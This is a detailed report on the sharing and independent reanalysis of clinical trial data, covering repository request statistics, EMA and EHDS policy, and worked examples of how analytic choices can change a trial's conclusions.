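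Danchev and colleagues examined 487 trial reports in JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, of which 334 included a declaration that data would be shared. The rate was lowest for industry-funded trials, at 61%, compared with 89% for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Eighty-nine reports listed a repository such as CSDR, YODA or Vivli, but by April 2020 only 17 of those trials had data there, including 7 of the 46 funded by industry.

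For 37 of the other 72, access to the data was conditional on an embargo or product approval, so not every missing dataset was a broken promise. Some of those data may have appeared later. Even so, a reader who followed the statement to the repository would usually have found no data.

The BMJ and PLOS Medicine require authors to share trial data. Naudet and colleagues cite a test of this policy in which investigators supplied enough data to reanalyze 46% of eligible trials. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 62%. A journal has little power over authors once it has published their article, and Naudet and colleagues suggest refusing later papers from those who don't share their data.

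Even fewer studies on public registries commit to sharing data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, examined 313,990 studies on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and found that 10.3% stated an intention to share IPD. The figure was 15.2% for industry-funded studies and 23.1% for phase 3 trials, the large late-stage tests that usually support approval. The question was left blank for more than a third of the studies, which the registry allows, so these percentages probably understate willingness to share. But stated willingness may not lead to sharing. Chen and colleagues cite a test of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered data on request, which yielded usable data for 123 (6.9%).

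### What regulators publish

Companies must send the EMA their evidence to get a drug approved, so the agency doesn't depend on their goodwill. Under Policy 0070, it publishes the clinical study reports and summaries from these applications, with personal details and commercial secrets removed. According to LexBlog, the policy excludes applications submitted before 2015 and trials that were never part of an application. Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, has a similar scheme called Public Release of Clinical Information.

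Publication in Europe has been patchy. The EMA released its first reports in October 2016 but suspended the work in December 2018 because of Brexit (Fernández López, 2024, *Legacy procedures*). It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines in 2020. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency resumed publication for drugs with new active substances whose assessments ended in September 2023 or later, and planned a further expansion from April 2025. The expansion would add all new applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, and major new uses of existing drugs (Quigley, 2024, *Clinical data publication*). Generics and biosimilars, which are copies of existing drugs, remain excluded.

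These duties to publish reports give outsiders no right to the IPD they would need for an independent calculation. Certara, a company that advises drug developers, says the EMA's expansion was originally meant to include IPD but currently doesn't.

The EMA would also struggle to release such data, because it doesn't normally hold them in a usable form. Companies send it summaries, or patient records as lists in PDF files, according to *Interim-Report on EMA's Clinical Study Data Proof-of-Concept Pilot*. The pilot is testing whether structured datasets would help the agency's own reviewers.

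### A future duty to release patient data

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that sets rules for reusing electronic health data in research, covers patient-level data. McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation* lists data from completed clinical trials among the categories covered. A public health data access body, which each member state must designate by 26 March 2027, will supervise researchers' access. Companies would then no longer be the only ones deciding whether outsiders may see their trial data.

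The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025 but applies in stages, according to Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force*. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029. Clinical trial data are not covered until March 2031, according to Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025).

The definition of a "completed" trial could greatly affect which data are available. More than half of the unavailable cancer trials in Modi and colleagues' audit were still going on, according to their sponsors, although most had already passed primary completion. If a trial counts as completed only when follow-up ends, companies could keep withholding the data behind a drug's approval for years after doctors start prescribing it.

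## How often trial data are requested, and for what purpose

Researchers have requested data from thousands of the trials whose data companies offer to share, and have published hundreds of articles using those data. Very few of the projects set out to check a company's result.

### Requests and publications so far

Vivli and CSDR publish running totals of their requests, CSDR's in *Metrics*, and Ross gave YODA's totals in a talk in April 2024.

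| | Vivli, October 2026 | CSDR, spring 2024 | YODA, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials listed | 8,711 | 3,072 | 459 |
| Requests | 2,233 | 757 | 385 |
| Approved | 1,054 | 484 | 368 |
| Refused | 281 | 117 | 2 |
| Withdrawn or abandoned | 865 | 218 | 11 |
| Published | 646 | 129 | 119 |

The rows overlap. Vivli's categories, including requests in progress and those awaiting revision, add up to 2,532, 299 more than the number of requests. Vivli doesn't explain the excess, but one company can approve a request that another refuses, and a team can withdraw after approval. CSDR's 218 includes 67 teams that dropped out after the review panel had approved their proposals, and its 117 refusals include proposals that the panel advised researchers to resubmit.

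The platforms also count publications differently. CSDR counts projects that have published, while Vivli and YODA count articles, and one project can produce several. Vivli's figure may include conference presentations, because its list covers projects that have "published or presented" results.

Demand for trial data through Vivli has grown quickly. The platform had received about 621 requests by November 2022, a little over four years after it opened, according to Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022). It received about 1,600 more in the next four years. At the end of each period, contributors had approved about half of all requests received so far.

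YODA has also grown, and had approved 431 proposals by January 2025, according to Clinical Leader. A year later, the Yale School of Public Health guide listed 215 publications from 166 projects, so at most 39% of approved projects had published anything. The true share is lower because YODA approved more proposals during 2025, but many of the newer projects are still under way. In August 2018, only 11 of the 82 teams with access had published.

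It seems normal for about a third of projects that request trial data to lead to a publication. On CSDR, 129 of the 374 projects whose data were ready had published. A US government repository of heart, lung and blood trials received 370 requests between 2000 and 2016, and 30% led to at least one publication, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, which describes a similar database for cancer screening trials.

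### Where requests are lost

CSDR's figures show how many proposals dropped out at each step before researchers got any data.

| Step | Entered | Refused or terms not agreed | Withdrew or stopped replying | In progress | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's check | 757 | 26 | 134 | 4 | 593 |
| Independent panel | 593 | 91 | 17 | 1 | 484 |
| Data sharing agreement | 484 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 384 |
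| Data preparation | 384 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 374 |

Almost two applicants gave up for every one refused by the sponsors or the panel. On Vivli, three requests are withdrawn for every one refused. A platform's refusal count therefore leaves out most of the requests that fail.

Sixty teams, one in eight of those CSDR approved, dropped out while arranging the contract. The panel had already accepted their science, so they probably left because of legal terms, delay or fading interest. Another 13 teams withdrew while they had access to the data. A further 60 ended with no known publication. They withdrew, stopped replying or had published nothing 18 months after their access closed.

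Vivli and CSDR don't publish researchers' reasons for withdrawing requests, so some requests listed as withdrawn may in effect have been refused. If a company tells an applicant that a trial never recorded the necessary measurements, the applicant may withdraw before the company formally refuses.

YODA's early records give some support to this suspicion. Ross and colleagues list eight requests that had been withdrawn or closed by August 2018. Five had run into a problem with the data or the platform. In two of these, the data couldn't answer the question, and in three, the researchers couldn't download the data as they wanted. Two other applicants never answered YODA's questions, and one team lacked the resources to go ahead. Some people had asked for things YODA couldn't supply, such as videos of endoscopies.

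By April 2024, researchers had withdrawn 3% of requests to YODA, compared with 39% of requests to Vivli. Much of this gap is probably because YODA counts only complete applications, not inquiries about unlisted trials. By August 2018, YODA had received 161 inquiries, of which 31 had led to a full request. The other researchers dropped out before YODA would have counted them as applicants.

Lack of funding is another likely reason for giving up. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues at the Duke Clinical Research Institute examined the 113 projects that had signed agreements with CSDR, YODA or a Bristol Myers Squibb platform by the end of 2015. Seventy-seven of them had no direct funding, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). An unfunded team that waits months for data could easily move on to paid work in the meantime.

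### Why researchers have requested nearly every YODA trial

Navar and colleagues found that researchers had requested data from only 505 of the 3,255 trials on the three platforms (15.5%), and from a quarter of the phase 3 trials. The share was far higher for YODA, at 68% of 270 trials in August 2018 and 89.5% of 459 in April 2024.

Ross and colleagues attribute the difference to how Johnson & Johnson prepares its data. The company removes identifying details from a trial's records when someone requests those records, whereas other companies prepared large collections in advance. YODA's list also grew partly through inquiries, so many trials had a potential user before YODA listed them.

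Navar and colleagues stopped counting less than two years after CSDR became a shared site. The share of trials requested tends to rise as a platform gets older, because a trial stays in the count once someone has requested it.

A few broad requests can also raise the share. One team asked YODA for all 123 trials it then listed, to study how well the participants represented ordinary patients. Preparing the data would have taken more than six months, so the team narrowed its request to trials whose data were ready. A project like this adds dozens of trials to the total without anyone closely examining any single trial's result. Researchers may also request trials they never use. Of 48 YODA projects that had published by October 2021, 17 analysed fewer trials than they had requested.

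Vivli reports 5,566 "studies accessed", about five for every signed agreement, so the figure could easily count popular trials several times. If it counted each trial once, it would represent 64% of the trials Vivli lists. But Burgwinkel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many shared datasets go unused, often because nobody requests them.

### How many projects set out to check a result

Only five of the 113 projects Navar and colleagues reviewed (4.4%) aimed to validate a trial's primary outcome. Fifty were secondary analyses of the treatment's effect, such as its effect in a subgroup of patients, and 31 examined the disease itself or aimed to predict who would respond to treatment.

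Navar had expected more projects to check the original trial results. She told Proffitt in *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* that scientists "aren't as interested in repeating someone else's work". She was pleased by the variety of the other projects, four of which used the data to study how people respond to placebos.

Requests to the US government's heart repository follow a similar pattern. Sean Coady and colleagues found that 72% of requests for its trial data between 2000 and 2016 were for new questions and only two were to verify the original findings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: demand for clinical trial data is rising*. Most of these weren't company trials, so distrust of industry can't have been much of a motive for checking them. But the low number suggests that company obstruction isn't the main reason checks are rare.

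A 2021 comparison of six platforms included the purposes of 586 approved requests on CSDR, YODA, Vivli and the Bristol Myers Squibb platform. Only four requests were for reanalysis or for corroborating earlier findings, three on CSDR and one on YODA.

Reanalyses are also rare among published articles. Anthony, Pellen and colleagues (2021), in *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use of clinical trial data*, found 89 articles that had reused data from CSDR or YODA by the end of 2019, and none that had reused data from Vivli. Of the 89, 48 were secondary analyses, 34 were meta-analyses, four were studies of research methods and three were reanalyses. Two of the three reanalyses were among the 20 articles that attracted the most attention online and in the press, so a lack of readers doesn't explain why there were so few.

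By YODA's own count, however, 24 of its first 100 requests listed validating previous research as a purpose. But applicants could list several purposes, and "validating" covers more than repeating a trial's main analysis. Someone pooling five trials to see whether a drug's benefit holds up could reasonably choose it, and 45 of the 100 requests were for meta-analyses. The 2021 comparison found one reanalysis among 159 approved YODA requests, and Anthony and colleagues found one among YODA's published articles. The 24% therefore better reflects the share of applicants with some interest in checking earlier work, which was the main purpose of perhaps 1% to 5% of projects.

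More recent evidence on why data are requested is limited, because Vivli doesn't break down its request totals by purpose. Vivli highlights 18 articles as prominent or notable uses of its data and, judging by their titles, none is a reanalysis. They include a formula for choosing between diabetes drugs, a model that predicts response to cancer immunotherapy and a study of withdrawal symptoms after stopping antidepressants.

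Some researchers ask Vivli for data to check trials, as refusals by Pfizer, Regeneron and Daiichi Sankyo show. According to Vivli's April 2026 list, Biogen also refused to supply data from a trial for a project called "Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research", saying the trial hadn't collected the required data. That reason is odd if the project only meant to repeat the trial's main analysis. But refusals are a poor sample of requests, and they don't show how many checks companies approved.

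*Data sharing and reuse in clinical research*, a survey of researchers in low- and middle-income countries, reports a somewhat higher figure. Fifty-seven respondents (8.9%) had used shared data for validation or reproduction. But the survey didn't focus on company trials, and three quarters of the data users had worked with observational studies.

### Who publishes from the data

The original investigators write most of the articles that reuse data from Johnson & Johnson's trials. Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials*, took 294 trials that were on YODA at the end of 2021 and whose main results had been published, then searched the articles citing those results for ones that had used the patient-level data. They found 1,699, of which the original investigators had written 1,169 (68.8%). About three quarters of the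 1,699 pooled data from several trials. Nobody had published a further analysis of 76 of the 294 trials.

The original investigators could use the data as soon as a trial ended, whereas YODA first offered Johnson & Johnson data in October 2014, years after many of these trials had finished. Elsewhere, too, outside researchers have published fewer articles than the trial teams. Ross cites a study of 20 trials funded by the US heart institute whose data had been shared. The trial teams had published 188 further articles, and researchers using the shared data had published 53.

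The balance can shift with time. Ross also describes a federally funded trial of the heart drug digitalis that ended in 1995. Researchers published 75 articles from the trial between 2002 and 2016, and outside researchers wrote 41 of them. The first article reported a quarter of the trial's 230 variables, and by 2016 researchers had reported 65%.

YODA accounts for only some of the 530 outside articles that Taherifard and colleagues found. It had counted just 157 publications by January 2025, a few weeks after their search ended. The same pooled article may appear under several trials, and some outsiders probably got their data directly from the company or the investigators. Articles counted as "external" if the original investigators didn't write them, so the category could include work by other company employees. Taherifard and colleagues, who include Johnson & Johnson staff and YODA's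 leaders, don't report how many articles were reanalyses. The 31% is therefore a generous measure of outside use, and is little guide to how often outsiders checked the original results.

### A rough estimate of how many trials get checked

CSDR's figures can be combined with Anthony and colleagues' classification to estimate how often a listed trial receives a published check.

CSDR listed 3,072 trials and received 757 proposals. Data were ready for 374 of these, and 129 led to a publication. If reanalyses made up the same share of those publications as in Anthony and colleagues' sample (3 of 89, or 3.4%), about four of the 129 were reanalyses. That is roughly one for every 175 proposals, or every 700 trials listed.

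The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The share of reanalyses hasn't changed since 2019.** If YODA's 24% applied instead, there would be 31 checks, or one for every 100 trials. This is almost certainly too high, given how few reanalyses YODA's users have published.
- **Each check covers one trial, and no two cover the same trial.** One large project could upset this. The companion project by Siebert's group covers dozens of trials, so its results alone could outnumber all the earlier checks.
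- **Unfinished projects publish nothing.** CSDR was expecting publications from another 47 projects. If all of them delivered, the estimate would rise to about six checks, or one for every 520 trials.
- **Unpublished checks don't count.** Navar warned that journals might not publish reanalyses that merely confirm a result. Some trials may have passed a check that nobody else knows about.

Dividing the number of listed trials by the number of published reanalyses is simpler and gives a similar answer. Around the end of 2019, CSDR and YODA together listed 2,457 randomised trials, and Anthony and colleagues had found three published reanalyses, or about one for every 800 trials. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely on the same three articles, but this one doesn't assume anything about how many proposals succeed. Adding Vivli's 4,920 trials would lower the rate to about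 one in 2,500, though including them is a little unfair because Vivli had opened only in 2018.

Both estimates leave out trials whose data companies don't offer. The audits of cancer trials and of four companies' drugs found that outsiders could request data from roughly half of the trials. If nobody can check the other half, CSDR's rate across all such trials falls to about one in 1,400.

These are averages, and researchers don't pick trials at random. A trial that has already caused a public dispute is probably much more likely to be checked than a routine one.

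Faster and more generous platforms would still produce few reanalyses. If all 757 of CSDR's proposals had led to a publication, and the share of reanalyses had stayed at 3.4%, there would have been about 26 reanalyses, or one for every 120 trials. CSDR could have reached a similar number with the same refusals, withdrawals and abandoned projects if a fifth of its published projects had been reanalyses.

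## How a reanalysis is done and which choices can change the result

To check a company's result, an outsider has to repeat the work of its statisticians, including any choices the analysis plan left open. Burgwinkel and colleagues note that in reviews by regulators such as the FDA, the size and even the direction of a treatment's effect could depend on the choice of outcome, participants and time of measurement, and on how missing data were handled.

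### From the collected data to a result

The most thorough reanalyses start from the data as collected and rebuild the dataset used for analysis. In a cancer trial that measures how long patients live without a relapse, for example, the raw files hold separate dates for each patient's entry into the trial, scans, operations and death. The reanalyst writes a program that finds the first relapse or death and counts the days since entry. For a patient with neither, the count stops at the last check-up, and the reanalyst may have to decide whether to treat a phone call as a check-up. Starting from the company's analysis dataset is quicker, but the reanalyst then has to trust everything the company did to produce it.

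The raw files contain mistakes too. *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* pooled 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 and found between 2 and 2,784 errors per 10,000 data fields. Staff copying information from medical records got about 6.6% of fields wrong. Modern electronic forms probably catch some of these errors, but a reanalyst who never sees the medical records inherits the rest.

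The next decision is who counts as a participant. Under the usual rule, intention to treat, statisticians analyse people in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped treatment or took the wrong one. This keeps the groups comparable, since people who quit a drug may be sicker than those who stay on it. *Applying the intention-to-treat principle in practice* describes a placebo-controlled trial in which participant 3113 got the bottle meant for participant 3133. When participant 3133 joined some weeks later, a staff member tried to fix the mistake by giving that person bottle 3113. The two numbers belonged to different groups, so both people had the wrong capsules. Intention to treat keeps them in their assigned groups, whereas an analysis by treatment received would swap them.

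This problem is harder in cancer trials, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens. An intention-to-treat analysis then compares people who took the drug early with people who took it late, which can hide a real effect on survival. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a reanalysis that used several methods to adjust for such switches in the ALTA-1L cancer trial.

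The protocol should name the primary outcome, but matching its wording to the data or the article takes judgement. *COMPare*, a project that monitored 58 misreported trials, found 756 discrepancies in how researchers had reported outcomes. The project later learned that it had misclassified two outcomes because the articles worded them differently from the plan.

Side effects need even more interpretation. Trial staff write down a patient's complaint in ordinary language, and a coder then gives it a term from a standard medical dictionary. Suppose that of 100 people on a drug, four report dizziness, four others light-headedness and another three faintness. An article that lists only side effects affecting at least 5% of people would omit all these complaints if they were coded under three separate terms, but would report a rate of 11% if they were coded under one. Because such choices can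 change the results, the outside team that reanalysed Study 329, a GSK trial of an antidepressant in adolescents, recoded its side effects.

The reanalyst also has to fill in or leave out missing values, then fit a statistical model that estimates the treatment's effect and its uncertainty. Sensible Medicine's *The Value of Reanalysis of a Clinical Trial*, a commentary on earlier published reanalyses, lists changes to the statistical method, the definition of the outcome, the handling of missing data and the choice of participants. Most of these changes seemed quite reasonable to the commentator, which suggests that a reanalysis cannot be expected to give a single correct answer.

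### An invented trial with four dropouts

In an invented trial, a company gives a sleeping drug to ten people with insomnia and a placebo to ten others. The outcome is the improvement in their score on a sleep questionnaire after eight weeks. At week four, three people on the drug quit because it makes them sick, and one person on the placebo moves away.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement at week eight, people who finished | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
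| Improvement at week four, people who quit | 8, 9, 10 | 6 |

If four patients drop out of a sleeping drug trial before week eight, nobody knows how they were sleeping by then. The company might use their last measurement, which is at least a real observation. An outside analyst might instead assume that they returned to their starting score, since people who stop taking a sleeping drug probably lose its benefit.

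| Assumption about the dropouts | Drug average | Placebo average | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They kept their week-four improvement | 9.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 (2.0 to 5.4) |
| They returned to their starting score | 7.0 | 5.4 | 1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |

The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The company correctly calculates an interval that lies wholly above zero and concludes that the drug works. The outsider, also calculating correctly, gets an interval that includes zero and concludes that the trial hasn't shown a benefit.

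They have also answered slightly different questions. The company's figure is closer to the drug's effect on people while they take it, and the outsider's is closer to its effect on everyone prescribed it, including those who can't tolerate it. Given why the three people quit, the outsider's assumption seems better for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug. But if the company chose its method before seeing the results, it hasn't manipulated anything.

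A reanalyst can also work out how badly the dropouts must have done to overturn the result. If the dropout on the placebo kept the 6-point improvement and the three on the drug each ended with a 5-point improvement, the interval still lies above zero. If those three ended with 4 points each, it doesn't. The company's conclusion therefore depends on whether people who had improved by 8 to 10 points kept about half of that after stopping the drug. This threshold is more useful to a reader than either answer alone, because a doctor may know whether keeping that much is plausible.

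Akl, Briel and colleagues did similar calculations for real trials in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up*. They took 235 reports of statistically significant results from five leading medical journals and varied the assumptions about participants lost to follow-up. In 31 of the reports (13%), the trial researchers hadn't stated whether they had lost anyone.

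### Five teams repeat a rectal cancer trial

Burgwinkel and colleagues tested how well outsiders can reproduce a real trial's results, using CAO/ARO/AIO-04, a German phase 3 trial published in 2015. The trial tested whether adding the drug oxaliplatin to standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy improved disease-free survival, roughly the time patients live without their cancer returning or spreading. Its investigators supplied the data directly rather than through a platform. Five teams of two or three doctoral students, each with at least one statistician, worked from the same file. Four teams used the programming language R, as the original analysts had, and one used Python.

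Three teams fully reproduced the analysis of disease-free survival, and the other two partly reproduced it. One of those two used Python software that lacked some of the original methods. All five teams reached the same conclusion as the original analysis from the main statistical test. None could reproduce the exact p-value, because the test uses random numbers and the teams didn't have the "seed", the setting that makes a computer generate the same random numbers again.

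Several other figures didn't match:

- **Missing records.** The original analysts' code had added 19 records of when cancer came back in or near its original site. The shared file lacked them, so no team could fully reproduce how often this happened.
- **Shifted age groups.** The teams got different results for some age groups until they moved the boundary between two of them by a year. The article had apparently described the groups wrongly. It had similar problems with tumour stage and with the tumour's distance from the anus.
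- **Median age.** None of the teams that tried could reproduce the median age of the control group.
- **Surgical outcomes.** The one team that checked how often surgeons had removed the whole tumour, and how often they had saved the anal sphincter, got different rates from the article's.

Poor documentation caused much of the trouble. The file came with German labels and no original data dictionary (a list explaining what each variable means), so the organisers had to write a short one. The article linked to the protocol and code, but the link was dead. Participants found the protocol, which contained the analysis plan, on another website, but only during the final meeting. The investigators had also merged some small groups of patients before running the main test, which they disclosed in an unofficial report but not in the article.

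One reanalysis team chose the wrong variables when counting the patients who had followed the protocol, and another had trouble including the last year of data in its survival curves. If either team had worked alone, it might have blamed the original analysts. But other teams reproduced the published figures, which showed that the errors were in the reanalyses.

Some teams also ran robustness checks. Two changed how the model accounted for differences between hospitals or tumour stages, and got very similar estimates of the drug's effect. Another used multiple imputation, replacing each missing scan result with several plausible values to reflect the uncertainty.

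Burgwinkel and colleagues call the reproduction a success, which seems fair for the main result, but they hadn't decided in advance how close a figure had to be to count as a match. The teams also had more help than a sceptic would usually get, since a doctor and a coordinator from the original trial gave them lectures on it and the doctor joined their discussions. However, they lacked documents that a good company package would include.

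The work took several hundred person-hours across the five teams, plus considerable time for training. An experienced team would need less. Burgwinkel and colleagues also think AI could do much of the work, and they cite a tool that cut the time needed to reproduce a published analysis from more than 30 hours to about one. That tool uses the original code as well as the article, so it would help less with a typical trial package.

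### An error that reversed the groups

An outsider can reproduce a result exactly and still miss a serious error. In one retracted lung disease trial, a coding error swapped the two groups. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had assigned half of 240 patients to a three-month programme run by specially trained nurses, and first reported that the programme reduced hospital stays and emergency visits. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, repeated the finding and later had to correct it.

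According to AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019), patients in the programme actually averaged 1.40 hospital stays and emergency visits for lung disease over six months, compared with 0.72 for those receiving usual care. Two statisticians then independently reanalysed the trial and found a smaller error in how missing values were handled. Johns Hopkins has since added a verification step at the beginning and end of every trial analysis.

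An outsider could have caught the reversal only with the original list of group assignments or some other clue, such as records of nurses' visits to patients who supposedly had usual care. If a sponsor shares a finished dataset in which the group labels are already wrong, anyone who repeats the analysis will get the same wrong answer.

Even the assignment list doesn't show which product people received if the products were mixed up before anyone took them. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* gives an anecdote about a blinded trial in which the labels on the treatment and the comparison product were swapped. The numbers and order of assignments looked correct, and nobody noticed the error until the researchers were interpreting the results after the trial.

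Mistakes like these can happen without bad intentions. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, surveyed 97 researchers about data management errors that had led to retractions, and inattention was the most common cause. Such errors still happen. A group in Beijing published a trial in January 2024 that found vaping better than nicotine gum for quitting smoking, and retracted it two months later because of "significant coding errors", according to Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024).

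### The reanalyst's own choices

Outside analysts can also choose their methods to get the answer they want. A reanalysis that overturns a famous trial will probably attract more attention than one that confirms it. An analyst who tries ten defensible methods and publishes only the one that makes the drug look worst is reporting selectively, as critics accuse companies of doing.

In *Assessment of Concordance Between Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project Data Requests*, Vazquez, Ross and colleagues compared what researchers said they would do in 48 YODA requests with what they published. No paper fully matched its request on every point.

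| Point of comparison | Full matches, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Main objective | 33 |
| Trials analysed | 28 |
| Primary outcomes | 31 |
| Secondary outcomes | 25 |
| Broad statistical method | 39 |

Vazquez and colleagues add that only one pair matched fully on both primary and secondary outcomes. This conflicts with the table, where 31 of the 48 pairs matched on one and 25 on the other, so at least eight must have matched on both. It may still be true that no pair matched on everything, but the exact figures may not be reliable.

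Many of the mismatches were probably innocent. Applicants write their requests before they see the data, and may find that a trial didn't measure what they need. An extra outcome also ruled out a full match. Changes to the primary outcome are more worrying, because researchers could make them after seeing which outcome gave the more striking result. But most of these projects were secondary analyses. Someone repeating a single trial's main analysis has less freedom, because the sponsor's plan already specifies the outcome and the method.

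A later comparison, which Ross presented in April 2024 while it was still under review, did find some full matches. The number of papers that matched their requests on "all reported characteristics" was 2 (1.4%), 19 (17.9%), 3 (4.2%) and 2 (50%). These percentages imply four groups of roughly 143, 106, 71 and 4 papers, probably from four platforms. It's unclear which group is YODA's.

The two findings are compatible. The later comparison found full matches in 26 of about 324 papers (8%), so a sample of 48 from one platform could contain none. The later test may also have been easier to pass, if papers couldn't fail on secondary outcomes that their requests never mentioned. Either way, more than four in five papers in each of the three large groups departed from the request in some respect.

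A public plan makes these changes visible but doesn't prevent them. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, a review of research registered in advance, found that selective reporting and switched outcomes were common. Somebody has to compare the plan with the paper to find such changes, and Vazquez and colleagues want researchers to explain any departures in their articles and reviewers to check for them.

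Siebert and colleagues used a stricter design for their reanalyses of European drug trials. A journal reviewed their plan in advance, and they divided the work so that nobody could steer a result towards or away from the published one. One researcher collected the data and prepared a file with the protocol and information about the trial's conduct. A second reanalysed the trial without access to any report of its results, and two others compared the reanalysis with the published results. This is about as much protection as a small team can arrange, although the second researcher might still have heard how a famous trial turned out.

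Sharing code lets other people find mistakes and undisclosed choices. The review of registered research came with its data, its code and a copy of the software setup, so a reader can regenerate the whole article by pressing one button. Researchers who use a secure research environment can't publish the data, but if they publish their code, the next approved team can run it. Sponsors and trial teams rarely share their own code. Of the 600 highly cited trials that Siena and colleagues examined, 27 came with an explicit promise to share code, and only three had both data and code already available.

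Using several teams shows how much the answer depends on who does the analysis, but it's expensive, and the teams may be less independent than they look. The five rectal cancer teams wrote separate plans before they met, but they attended the same lectures, talked to one another and used the same data dictionary. They also worked from the same file, which was missing 19 records, and agreement between the teams couldn't make up for the missing data.

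There is little evidence on how well these safeguards work. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review, looked for studies of 69 measures meant to make research more reliable and found none for 52 of them. Keeping the published results from the reanalyst still seems worth the trouble for a disputed trial, where each side will suspect the other of choosing a convenient method.

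### What the data cannot show

A reanalysis can't recover events that nobody recorded. If trial staff never asked about suicidal thoughts, or recorded a patient who quit because of side effects as having "moved away", those harms will be missing from the data. Even if a reanalysis reproduces the original results exactly, a low rate of side effects may just mean that trial staff didn't look hard for them.

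Wrong measurements cause a similar problem. In ROCKET AF, the rivaroxaban trial with the faulty blood-testing device, an outsider who relied on the device's readings would have included its errors in the reanalysis. An outsider would need independent laboratory results from the same patients to estimate the size of those errors.

Problems with how data are produced or collected may be more common than errors in the analysis. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* examined 884 retraction notices from clinical and laboratory research. It found that 42% described problems with producing or collecting the data, such as faulty measurements or misidentified subjects, while 28% described problems with preparing or analysing them. Reanalysis is much better at finding the second kind. It can sometimes expose the first, for instance when the data contain impossible dates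 or suspiciously similar patients, but it can't distinguish a plausible false entry from a true one.

Regulators' inspectors can visit a hospital and compare the database with patients' medical records, which platform users can't do. Terré, Naudet and Ioannidis (2025), in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, found that published articles didn't reflect these inspections, even when inspectors had doubted the data's reliability. A platform user could therefore spend months reanalysing data without knowing about those doubts.

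Better statistics also can't fix a trial that made the wrong comparison. A company can make its drug look good by testing it against a weak rival, or against too low a dose of a strong one. The reanalyst will correctly find that the company's drug did better, but the trial has no patients who took the rival at a proper dose. A doctor who knows the alternatives could spot this flaw in the protocol without requesting any data.

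## What happens when outsiders repeat the original analysis

Outsiders who obtain a trial's data and follow the original method nearly always reach the original conclusion. In three surveys, outsiders did this for 30 trials in total, and no conclusion changed. Yet a much-cited 2014 review found that about a third of published reanalyses changed the advice on whom to treat. Both findings are probably correct, but neither is a good guide to how often companies' results are wrong. The surveys lacked data for most of the trials selected, and the review covered only reanalyses that someone had chosen to do and managed to publish.

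### Published reanalyses

Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched MEDLINE, a large index of medical journals, for articles that had used a trial's patient records to retest the trial's hypothesis. They found 37 reanalyses, of which 13 (35%) changed the conclusion about treatment. Nine implied that doctors should treat more patients, one that they should treat fewer, and three that they should treat different ones.

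That result is odd if you expect reanalysis to expose overselling. It probably arose because 32 of the 37 reanalyses shared at least one author with the original article, and people who have run a trial have reason to look for a benefit that the first analysis missed. Only five reanalyses had entirely independent authors. 2 Minute Medicine's *Conclusions can change following reanalysis of randomized clinical trial data* reports that independent authors were not significantly more or less likely to change the conclusion, but five cases are far too few to detect a difference.

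Most of the 37 reanalyses were robustness checks. Eighteen used a different statistical approach, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (Conger, 2014) describes a trial of injections for bleeding veins in the oesophagus. The original authors concluded that the injections reduced deaths but didn't stop the bleeding from coming back. The reanalysts used another statistical model of risk and concluded that the injections stopped the bleeding from coming back but didn't reduce deaths, so they would have treated patients who had bled again rather than those most likely to die. In another case, reanalysts reached a different conclusion about how to dose an anaemia drug after adopting an updated blood threshold for starting treatment. The original authors had made no mistake in that case, but some other reanalysts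 found errors, such as patients who should not have been in the analysis.

Timothy Platts-Mills and Christopher Jones, two emergency physicians, objected that the search was too narrow. Ebrahim's team had looked only at articles that MEDLINE labels as clinical trials, and many reanalyses don't carry that label. Platts-Mills and Jones pointed to at least seven reanalyses of a single stroke trial that the search had missed.

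Ebrahim and Ioannidis (2015), in *Reanalyses of Trial Results*, accepted the point but said that dropping the restriction would have left them with 112,330 articles to screen. They instead ran a quick search for "reanalysis" in titles and found reanalyses of four more trials, two of them by independent authors. Two of the four might have changed who gets treated. Adding all four would bring the totals to 15 changed conclusions out of 41 (37%) and seven independent reanalyses (17%), which would barely change the main findings. They thought it unlikely that they had missed many others, which seems optimistic, since their reply cites only one of the seven stroke reanalyses.

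The bigger problem is that the 35% can't be generalised to all published trials, because the 37 trials in the study weren't a random sample. Yet Conger's article, which Stanford published to announce the study, opens by suggesting that up to a third of published trials could be reanalysed in ways that change their conclusions. Later in the article, Ioannidis, the study's senior author, says the high proportion may be "an artifact", since a reanalysis that matches the original is hard to publish.

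### Surveys that chose the trials first

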